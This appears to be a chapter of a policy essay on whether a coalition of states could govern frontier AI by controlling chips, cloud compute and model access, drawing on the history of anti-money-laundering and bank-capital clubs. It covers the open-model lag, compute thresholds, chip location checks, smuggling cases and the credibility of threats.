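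How far Chinese models trail American ones can depend on the test. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end web design. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

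A test from November suggests a smaller gap in hacking. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story, reports that the testing company Vals had models try to hack two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73 percent. But the gap was wider on the harder network, where they scored 27 and 21 out of 31, and two networks are too few to overturn the other results.

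### Learning from another model's answers

Some of the followers' speed may come from using the leaders' models. In *distillation*, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. The leader has already paid for the research behind those answers, so the follower can produce similar ones more cheaply. The follower still needs a reasonably good model to start with and chips to train it.

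A follower usually learns less this way than it would from a copy of the weights. It can imitate only the stronger model's outputs, and a model that refuses to write attack software gives it few examples to copy. This could explain why Kimi K3 was good at website design but poor at hacking. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that the hacking results support him. The results are consistent with the accusation, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

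Distillation from a closed model passes through the hub at first, because the follower has to query the leader's servers. A club could therefore make distillation harder by requiring its companies to check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. But the club couldn't control answers the follower had already collected. If the stronger model is open, the follower can run it on its own machines without anyone's permission.

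### Theft and published methods

Theft could remove the delay. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A thief who copies the leader's weights gets its current model, perhaps before the public does. Governments and companies that steal a model have good reason to keep quiet, so the thief's country might gain a frontier model that would not show up in any measure of open models.

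A club can do more about theft than about most other routes, because the weights it most wants to protect are on its members' machines. It can require those members to guard the weights better without having to persuade any outsider. But better security only keeps that level of capability from outsiders until someone releases an open model that matches it.

Methods spread even when developers keep their models' weights private. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and developers everywhere have used it since. Leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models, but DeepSeek described its methods when it released its R1 model in January 2025. A published idea is even harder to withdraw than released weights. Secrecy also hurts the club's own universities and smaller companies, which learn from the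 same papers.

### Why a limit on training runs goes out of date

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. This causes trouble for any rule that applies to training runs above a fixed size. Suppose a club regulates runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that a run of that size is just enough to produce some dangerous ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

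$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{a^{t}}$$

Three possible rates give very different results:

| Fall per year ($a$) | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| 6 times | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 15 months |
| 16 times | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 months |

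At each of these rates, a developer could soon produce the dangerous capability without the rule applying to it. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP pose systemic risks (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). After two years, training a model with the same capability would still take just over $10^{25}$ FLOP at the slowest rate, but well under that at the other two.

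Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough check on the slowest rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, less than a sixth as much. That is a fall by a factor of nearly 3 a year, and the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster, because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher. One pair cannot establish a general rate, but this one suggests that 3 is a cautious assumption rather than an alarmist one.

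A fixed limit on training compute can already miss models that are as capable as those it covers. xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 all score between 147 and 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, but their estimated training compute is $5 \times 10^{26}$, $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP respectively. A limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have covered only Grok 4, which had the lowest score of the three. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 figure would have to be about 86 times too high for the model to have used no more compute than Kimi K2.5.

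The club could lower its threshold every year to keep up. If it lowered the threshold by a factor of 16 each year, after two years it would have to regulate training runs of $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used more than that in 2023 to train Yi-34B, a model far weaker than GPT-4. The rule would then cover many harmless models, and their developers would have good reason to object. Smaller runs are also harder to detect.

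The rule's effect also depends on which training it counts. Developers first train a *base model* in one long run, then improve it with further training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from the later training. A rule that counted only the first run would have treated the two models as equally capable.

### What a copy does not provide

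Outsiders still need chips to use the models they download. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory apiece. If those eight chips could serve 100 people at once (an invented figure), an outsider would need 80,000 chips to serve a million at once. A criminal who wants the model only for himself would still need eight chips, which he can rent.

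Gomes uses a similar distinction to argue that cheap models don't make poorer countries independent. Of the 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 offer graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A government elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it on ordinary machines, but it cannot train the next frontier model that way. If developers stop giving away weights, the government will have only the last version it downloaded.

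The need for chips also shrinks over time. Gomes cites estimates that the price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A club that controls the large data centres would therefore have about a year before some frontier abilities were available on a desktop computer.

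The harm that worries governments most may not require many chips. AISI estimates that one long attempt to break into its simulated company cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Chip restrictions can stop an outsider from offering a model to its whole economy, but they do little to stop a single attacker who can afford these sums.

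Open models also weaken the club's threats by reducing $L$, because an outsider that loses access to a closed model can turn to an open one. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, and that closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long. At that ratio, an outsider that lost a model capable of 12-hour tasks could still use one capable of about 7-hour tasks.

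Losing access to the club's models would hurt a software company, but the company could probably bear it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Losing new chips is harder to make up for, so threatening to withhold chips should win the club more obedience than threatening to withhold models.

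### How long the delay lasts

If current practice continues, a capability that appears in a public closed model will probably reach an open one four to eight months later. The club may have a little more time, because companies often test their models privately before releasing them. It may have less time for abilities that are easy to distil, such as website design, and more for those that leading companies withhold from customers.

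For a developer that trains without a leader's help, the delay depends on how quickly it gets more compute as well as on how quickly methods improve. Suppose its largest possible run is ten times too small for some capability. If its compute grows by a factor of $b$ each year, it reaches the capability after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln (a \cdot b)}$$

years. With a normal supply of chips, let $b$ be 2.5, in line with the growth in sales of AI computing power. With no new chips, $b$ is 1. If the compute needed falls 3 times a year, a complete cut in chip supply extends the wait from 14 months to 25. If it falls 16 times a year, the same cut extends it only from 7 or 8 months to 10. The faster methods improve, the less time a club gains by withholding chips, and smuggling or domestic production would reduce the gain further.

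These figures also assume that the leaders keep improving their models. If the club's own companies stopped at some level of capability, the followers might soon slow down too, because they would have no better answers to distil and fewer new methods to copy. Or they might reach the same level within months and keep improving. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. I would not rely on that date, because catching up is easier than leading and the data come from a period when the followers always had leaders to follow.

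Even a short delay is useful if defenders act during it. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Firefox's developers can release their fixes sooner to close the gap that GLM 5.3 exploited, a change that should take much less than six months. Other defenders are slower. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

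## What it costs to see whether outsiders comply

A club can punish a breach only after somebody notices it, so its threat depends on $p$, the chance that somebody does. Financial clubs kept $p$ fairly high while spending little of their own money, because banks did most of the watching and already had most of the records.

Financial clubs achieved a fairly high $p$ while spending little of their own money, because banks did most of the monitoring and already had most of the records.

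### Why banks were cheap to watch

A bank can't run accounts without knowing how much each customer has and where each payment went, so most of the records an investigator wants exist before any regulator asks for them. Money-laundering rules add to these records by requiring the bank to check who a customer is, find out who really owns a company, and report some transactions to the government.

Banks in a few countries also handle a large share of international payments. In figures that Simmons cites, American and British banks accounted for 240,000 of the SWIFT settlement messages between banks in the G10 countries, and banks in the rest of the group accounted for 290,000. Two governments therefore had authority over the banks behind 45 percent of those messages. Checking on other governments is also cheap, because FATF borrows inspectors from its members instead of employing a large staff.

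The US Treasury runs the world's largest system for reporting cash transactions. Simmons cites an industry estimate that it cost American banks as much as $136 million a year, about 0.14 percent of the highest estimate of drug profits passing through the American financial system. The true cost may have been lower, since banks disliked such rules and had a reason to exaggerate their cost.

But the 136 million covers only one kind of report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* cites an estimate that financial institutions spent 40.7 billion dollars in the United States and 274.1 billion worldwide on all their work against financial crime in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, the bureau that collects American banks' reports, 229 million dollars and 350 staff. By these figures, American institutions spent roughly 180 dollars for every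 dollar in FinCEN's budget. The governments that required monitoring paid little for it compared with the firms that carried it out.

Countries without a vote also pay. Sharman (2008) argues in *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* that developing countries maintain an expensive system to satisfy powerful outsiders but don't use it where it could help them most. Their spending is part of $c$ in the compliance condition. A club that makes outsiders pay for monitoring therefore raises both $p$ and $c$, and part of the added threat only offsets the added cost.

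### A law on paper and a law that works

Records are of little use if nobody demands them. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions by law, but regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, and few banks complied before then. When the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, a small sum for a large bank, reporting rose sharply across the industry, though some customers also became more evasive.

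A similar gap exists between countries. Anyone can read a statute, so a country can hardly hide that it has no law against money laundering. Finding out whether a country's police and courts enforce such a law takes a long inspection. FATF's inspectors found the failures behind the 84 percent of low ratings in the least developed countries, but a club that only counted laws would miss them and badly overestimate compliance.

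The chance of catching an individual crime is lower still, so a financial club can know a lot about a country's controls and miss much of the dirty money that gets past them. According to The Tribune, FATF's president said in October 2026 that in Thailand stolen money can leave the financial system three to five minutes after it leaves the victim's account. Victims take 20 hours on average to realise what happened, and around 70 percent of people defrauded by organised scam centres never report it.

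That would not be good enough for the worst harms from AI, because a single missed training run might produce the model the rule was meant to prevent.

### What there is to see in AI

No single set of records does for AI what a bank's accounts do for money. A club would have to piece its picture together from several sources:

| What to look at | Who can see it | What it shows | What stays hidden |
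|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers, distributors, customs | How many chips a country bought | Where the chips went next |
| Data centres and their power draw | Host state, power company, anyone with satellite images | The largest run the site could carry out | Whether it is carrying one out, and for whom |
| Cloud customers | The provider | Who is renting, and how much | What exactly they are doing |
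| Training runs | The developer and its provider | The compute used | The training data and the ability of the result |
| Model tests | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise invited testers | Ability on the day of the test | Models that the developer keeps to itself |
| Staff reports | Employees | Plans and internal results | Whatever nobody reports |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short 2025 brief, recommends starting with compute because it is physical and countable. The brief also says that researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party, which is a reason not to start with the models.

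### Finding out where a chip is

A chip designer knows its first buyer, but chips are harder to track once that buyer resells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, has few people to do this, so several proposals would have chips report their own location.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server cannot be more than

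$$d = \frac{v \cdot t}{2}$$

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in southern China, some 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds over the same kind of cable.

The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay. A late or missing answer is only a reason to inspect. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the check also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests running the cheap check on everything and sending inspectors when something looks odd. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached much the same conclusion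 after comparing the costs and benefits of the two methods.

The check itself should cost very little. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain for several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) projects that the Act, the main American proposal, would require ten more officials at BIS and cost 12 million dollars through 2031. As with banks, the government would pay less than the companies. The office did not count what exporters would spend on trackers or inspections, because budget rules do not treat the conditions of an export licence as a new burden on companies.

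People disagree about whether the method would work at scale. In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's association called the Act's requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Two sources told Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres.

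Google, though, tracks machines in its own buildings. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects, with some merit, that location techniques can be easy for an adversary to defeat. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, want to identify each chip by its physical peculiarities because they do not think the current proof of identity is safe once an adversary has physical possession of the chip. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. For now, location checks are better suited to catching a dishonest distributor than a government with good engineers.

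### The state of the law

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including inspections, certificates from an American-owned operator, and the timed check. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the text cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch". The bill would help a club detect a breach but would not let it switch off the chips.

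A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The same week, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neocloud" customers, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run software that can report where the chips are.

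### What the smuggling cases show

Chip smuggling is the best available test of how often anyone notices a breach. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought 56 chips for $1.7 million, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

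The 56 chips cost about 30,000 dollars each. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be worth about 20 billion dollars. The cases C4ADS found are worth less than 0.1 percent of that. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and an H100-equivalent is a unit of performance, not a chip. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

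Investigators with legal powers have found much more, including large networks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. If the charges are true, even two billion dollars' worth would be a tenth of the rough total. In *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office counts at least eight networks with deals of more than 100 million dollars each.

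They often get noticed late. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported 4.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and was under criminal investigation in the United States by November 2026. (Megaspeed says that it complies with export law, and nobody has proved otherwise.)

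Suppose the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering a given network in any quarter. Over three years, their chance is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} = 0.72$$

or 72 percent. That could be enough to deter a company that expects to need the club's goods for years. But most of the chips will have arrived by then, and they go on working. The same $p$ can thus support a punishment while doing little to stop a training run.

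It is also unclear from these cases how far the governments along the route are to blame. Chips may pass through Malaysia because its government chooses to ignore them, or because it has too few customs officers. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Distinguishing governments that are unwilling to act from those that lack the staff would take something like FATF's inspections, which no AI body carries out.

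Nvidia's conduct resembles that of the banks before 1985. A company that profits from a sale has little reason to ask where the goods went. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The company began to require tracking abroad only when he was about to face hostile questions in Congress. Private monitoring saves a government money, but the government still has to check the monitors, and BIS struggles with this. Avellar puts the whole agency's 2027 budget request at $450 million and describes its technology as outdated. Private auditors could do some of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

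### Buildings and power

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,000 of them. If each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 13 months at that site and about six weeks at a 100-megawatt site.

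This narrows the search considerably. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of more than 10 megawatts, and only a minority of them held AI chips. A club could keep a list of that length, but it would grow as better methods let smaller sites do the same work.

The UN brief suggests checking what a known site does by installing power meters, monitors on the connections between chips, and seals that reveal tampering. Steady power use and heavy traffic among thousands of chips would suggest training. The devices could not read the computation itself, which gives a state a reason to accept them but limits what they can prove. The host state would also have to let somebody install them.

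### The cloud provider as a monitor

A cloud provider comes closest to a bank because it keeps accounts for its customers and can close them. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme would require it to look closely at any customer whose total compute use approached a set threshold.

The provider can estimate that total from its bills. If a customer rents $N$ chips for $h$ hours, the compute is

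$$C = 3600 \cdot N \cdot h \cdot s \cdot u$$

where $s$ is the most operations a chip can perform in a second and $u$ is the fraction of that speed the customer achieves. An H100 has an $s$ of about $10^{15}$, and 0.4 is a plausible value for $u$. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then takes 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for 96 days. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, the bill comes to nearly 140 million dollars.

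Nobody places an order like that anonymously. The customer normally has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff and reserve the machines in advance. Egan and Heim would have the provider confirm the company's identity, its directors and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, and ask what the compute is for. Where use builds up gradually, alerts would go off at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would keep records and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. (One suggested warning sign is that the customer comes from a country on FATF's high-risk list, so the AI scheme would borrow a judgement from the financial club.)

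Checking whether outsiders comply should cost far less in frontier AI than in banking. A bank must identify everyone who opens an account, whereas only a handful of models would have crossed Egan and Heim's compute threshold when they wrote. The companies that rent out that much compute can afford a few investigators.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, besides keeping records, a provider could protect its customers' models from theft, verify what customers report to the government, and refuse service to those who break the rules. Providers can probably use the data they already collect to distinguish training from ordinary use and to measure the compute consumed.

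President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sought to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from renting foreign clusters large enough to train advanced models. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

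The comparison with banks fails in two ways. If a developer owns its data centres or is closely tied to its provider, the provider would be reporting on itself or its partner. And by Simmons's figures, two cooperative governments could reach nearly half of a major payment network, but the AI customers that most worry those governments can use Chinese clouds outside their reach.

### What compute records do not reveal

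A bill for 69 million chip-hours looks the same whether the customer is training a model to write software or to design proteins. Customers can state a purpose, but providers have trouble checking it. Some providers sell services designed to keep them from seeing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently verify what data went into a model, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

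Compute records are an equally poor guide to what the finished model can do, since models such as Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after very different amounts of compute. Egan and Heim note that some specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing large amounts of compute. Their threshold would not catch such models, and they do not claim that it would. A regulator can use compute records to decide whom to question, but needs other evidence to answer the questions.

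### Tests and staff

Learning what a model can do requires testing it. This is easy for open-weight models, as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 showed, so the club can measure the abilities of an outsider's open-weight models well.

Testing a closed model requires the developer's consent. The UN brief describes a way to make consent easier to give. The developer supplies the model and the examiner supplies a test, both in encrypted form, and a secure part of the chip runs the test on the model using code that both sides have read. Each side learns the score and nothing else. Recent chips can do some of this, although the protection may not hold against a state's intelligence service. More ambitious designs would build verification into the chip. Some experts told the board that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and others that it was impossible.

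Employees may know things that meters can't measure, such as why a company started a run and what its private tests found. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would give informants who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. It would also forbid employers to retaliate. Neither the reward nor the protection would help an engineer much in a country whose government regards talking to the club as treason.

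### Putting a number on $p$

Nobody has measured $p$ for AI. The values below are guesses, based on the evidence so far, at the chance that the club notices within about two years.

| What the outsider does | Rough $p$ | Who pays to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Has no law against money laundering | Almost 1 | Governments that lend inspectors |
| Has the law but does not enforce it | High once an inspection takes place | The same governments, and the country itself |
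| Lets restricted chips pass through | 0.1 to 0.5 now, higher with location checks | Exporters and chip owners |
| Has a company train a very large model on a member's cloud | Close to 1 if providers must report | Cloud providers |
| Hosts the same run in its own data centres | Around 0.5, since the site is visible but its use is not | Intelligence agencies |
| Keeps a dangerous model secret | Low, unless somebody talks | Whoever protects the informant |

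Several weak methods can be useful in combination. If location checks would expose half of all breaches and informants would independently expose a fifth, the two together would expose $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8$, or 60 percent. Combining methods that rely on the same chips or the same company gains less, because they are not independent.

For secret models and for runs in an outsider's own data centres, $p$ is unlikely to rise much unless the outsider admits inspectors. The club could make refusing an inspection a breach of the rule. Everyone would see a refusal, however well the state hid its models. But a state with nothing forbidden to hide may also refuse, because the location and capacity of its data centres can reveal military secrets.

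## Whether the states at the hub will act together, threaten credibly and reward compliance

When a club cuts off an outsider, the members' own companies lose a customer, so members may prefer to overlook a breach they have noticed. In the compliance condition, $q$ is the chance that they act anyway. Members must also promise that an outsider that follows the rule will keep its access.

### A threat too large to use

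In 1988 the US Congress tried to use the American clearing system, through which banks settle dollar payments, against drug money. The Kerry Amendment required the Treasury to negotiate with other countries so that their banks would record every cash deposit above 10,000 dollars and share information in drug investigations. If a bank refused, the president could bar it from the clearing system.

Few international banks could have borne that loss, yet the amendment had little effect. Simmons gives four reasons. Money laundering was so widespread that there was no short list of culprits to threaten. The Treasury opposed the policy it was supposed to carry out. The other two reasons were fears that foreigners would build alternatives to the American clearing system and that they would retaliate against American banks.

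The last two fears grow with the size of the penalty, so the threat of a very large penalty can deter less than the threat of a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider would lose 100 if excluded, but the United States would exclude it only 1 percent of the time. The expected loss is 1. If the United States would impose a penalty of 5 half the time, the expected loss is 2.5. The sanctions of FATF, which was founded a year after the amendment, are more like the smaller penalty. According to Simmons, its sanctions against members start with a letter from its president and end with expulsion.

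The American and British agreement on bank capital had much quicker results, and Japan, Germany and France soon accepted most of it. London and New York were the two obvious places for an international bank to be, so a bank that fell short of the standard in one could not escape it by moving to the other. Each government also only had to apply to foreign banks in its own city a rule it was already imposing on its own banks, which is less of a burden than barring foreigners from the dollar.

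The agreement may have involved more coercion than Simmons's account suggests. Walter (2019), in *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting*, cites Oatley and Nabors's assessment that the United States extracted gains from Japan by threatening to exclude Japanese banks from both cities. If so, the threat worked partly because the regulators of the two centres had already agreed.

### When the centre disagrees

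The states at the hub do not always agree. In *Why are international standards not set?*, James and Quaglia (2023) compare four attempts to regulate shadow banking (lending and investing outside ordinary banks). For each, they ask whether the main jurisdictions, the United States, the European Union and China, agreed, and whether the international bodies of regulators did.

| What they tried to regulate | Main jurisdictions | Regulators | Result |
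|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services sold by big technology companies | Disagreed | Disagreed | General statements only |
| Very large investment funds | Agreed | Disagreed | Detailed proposals, then postponement |
| Money market funds | Disagreed | Agreed | Vague standards with optional parts |
| Banks' holdings of securitised loans (loans bundled and sold to investors) | Agreed | Agreed | Precise and strict rules |

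Money market funds take in savers' money and lend it for short periods. In 2011 American funds cut their dollar funding to European banks by two-thirds, and the European Union wanted stricter rules. But the United States held 53 percent of the industry's assets and China 18 percent, so the two countries would have paid much of the cost of rules that partly protected others.

The American fund industry defeated its own regulator's plans. Ireland and Luxembourg, where many European funds are based, resisted the French and British proposals. China's securities regulator, unusually, objected jointly with the Chinese fund industry. The main dispute was over how funds should value what they own, and the final text of 2012 let each jurisdiction choose.

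Simmons assumes that the centre wants the rule and suffers when others ignore it. For money market funds, part of the centre was causing the harm. The same could easily happen with frontier AI, since the United States has most of the leading developers and would bear most of the losses from restraining them, while an accident or attack could cause damage anywhere.

Agreement among governments did not settle how to regulate large investment funds. In 2010, leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which adds large emerging economies to the G7, endorsed a plan for institutions whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. Bank supervisors feared a run on a huge fund, but securities regulators thought that rules designed for banks did not fit funds, and the fund industry helped them stall the work on funds. An AI club could split in the same way if its members' trade ministries, armed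 forces and safety institutes wanted different things from it.

James and Quaglia chose their cases to fill the four boxes and relied partly on twelve interviews, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Their shorter account, *Why international standards are (sometimes) not set*, helps explain why the fourth case succeeded. It notes that the United States and the European Union had fairly similar amounts of banking business at stake. Neither was asking the other to pay for its own protection.

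### Letting possible rivals in

A club can also keep its hub by admitting the states most able to build another. China's entry into FATF took a little over two years. In late 2004 a European regulator called China's part in international work against money laundering "minimal", according to Risk.net's *FATF invite for China*, but FATF's officials chose to engage with China. In February 2005 FATF welcomed China as an observer (FATF 2005), after the Chinese authorities had promised to carry out FATF's recommendations and undergo an inspection.

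China passed its first law against money laundering in late 2006. China Daily's *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007) reports that in June 2007 it issued detailed rules requiring banks to report suspicious transactions, which cleared the way for it to join FATF that month. Membership imposed duties but also offered a reward, since it was expected to help Chinese banks expand overseas, according to Central Banking's *Chinense membership of FATF*.

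FATF did not wait until China complied fully. According to FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*, the inspection found serious gaps on some of the most important recommendations, so China had to report its progress at every plenary. Russia had moved even further. Simmons found it on FATF's public list of uncooperative countries in early 2001, and BFSB's *FATF Plenary Report* (2003) records its admission as a full member, together with South Africa, after positive evaluations. (Entry is not permanent protection. FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.)

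The Basel Committee expanded after the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 leaders called on the bodies that write financial standards to review their membership. It invited China, Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia in March 2009 (Basel Committee 2009) and added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore in June (Basel Committee 2009). Its chairman, Nout Wellink, told Investment Executive that a larger membership would increase the "global reach and acceptance" of the standards.

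All the invited countries joined, and by 2019 none had left or threatened to leave. Walter finds no rival body run by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (a "BRICS Basel"), although these countries had sought alternatives to Western-led institutions in development finance. Officials often seemed perplexed when he asked about a rival. He thinks they valued what membership taught them about managing complicated financial systems, even when they had little influence over the rules.

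Admission may not be the only reason that possible rivals did not build an alternative to the Basel Committee. Asian central banks suggested one years before the enlargement of 2009, and nothing came of it while most of them were still outside. A rival set of bank rules is worth little if foreign lenders do not recognise it. The enlargement therefore shows that a club can admit possible rivals without falling apart, but it is weaker evidence that they would otherwise have built their own.

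### The promise inside the threat

A threat gives an outsider a choice only if complying will spare it the punishment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" stops a person only if he believes that nobody will shoot him for standing still. Writers on coercion call this implied promise not to punish compliance an *assurance*.

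Let $a$ be the chance that an outsider loses access even though it has complied. Refusing brings an expected loss of $p \cdot q \cdot L$, and complying brings one of $a \cdot L$. The threat's contribution to the decision is the difference:

$$(p \cdot q - a) \cdot L$$

If $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, the incentive to comply is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4$ when compliance guarantees access. If a compliant outsider still has a 30 percent chance of losing access, the incentive falls to $(0.4 - 0.3) \times 10 = 1$. At 40 percent it is zero, and a larger penalty does not help, because it raises the expected loss from complying as much as the expected loss from refusing.

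The formula treats $p \cdot q$ as the refuser's total chance of losing access. If refusers also face the unrelated 30 percent risk, their total chance is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$, and the incentive is $(0.58 - 0.3) \times 10 = 2.8$. The incentive then falls by less than the formula implies, but still substantially.

Pauly uses the same idea in *When Do Threats Work?* (2025) to explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on how researchers count. He describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish compliance less believable.

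His main cases concern nuclear weapons. South Africa's government faced demands to give up both its nuclear programme and apartheid, and concluded that giving up the programme would not end the sanctions. Iraq's leaders came to believe in the 1990s that no amount of compliance would lift theirs. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose to do without the inspectors.

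Pauly suggests three remedies. The coercing state can separate its demands and offer relief for each concession. It can restrain allies and domestic opponents who might punish the target anyway. And it can disclose what it already knows about the target, so that an honest admission does not lead to new demands. The United States and Britain did much of this before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. Eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, which probably made such promises harder to believe.

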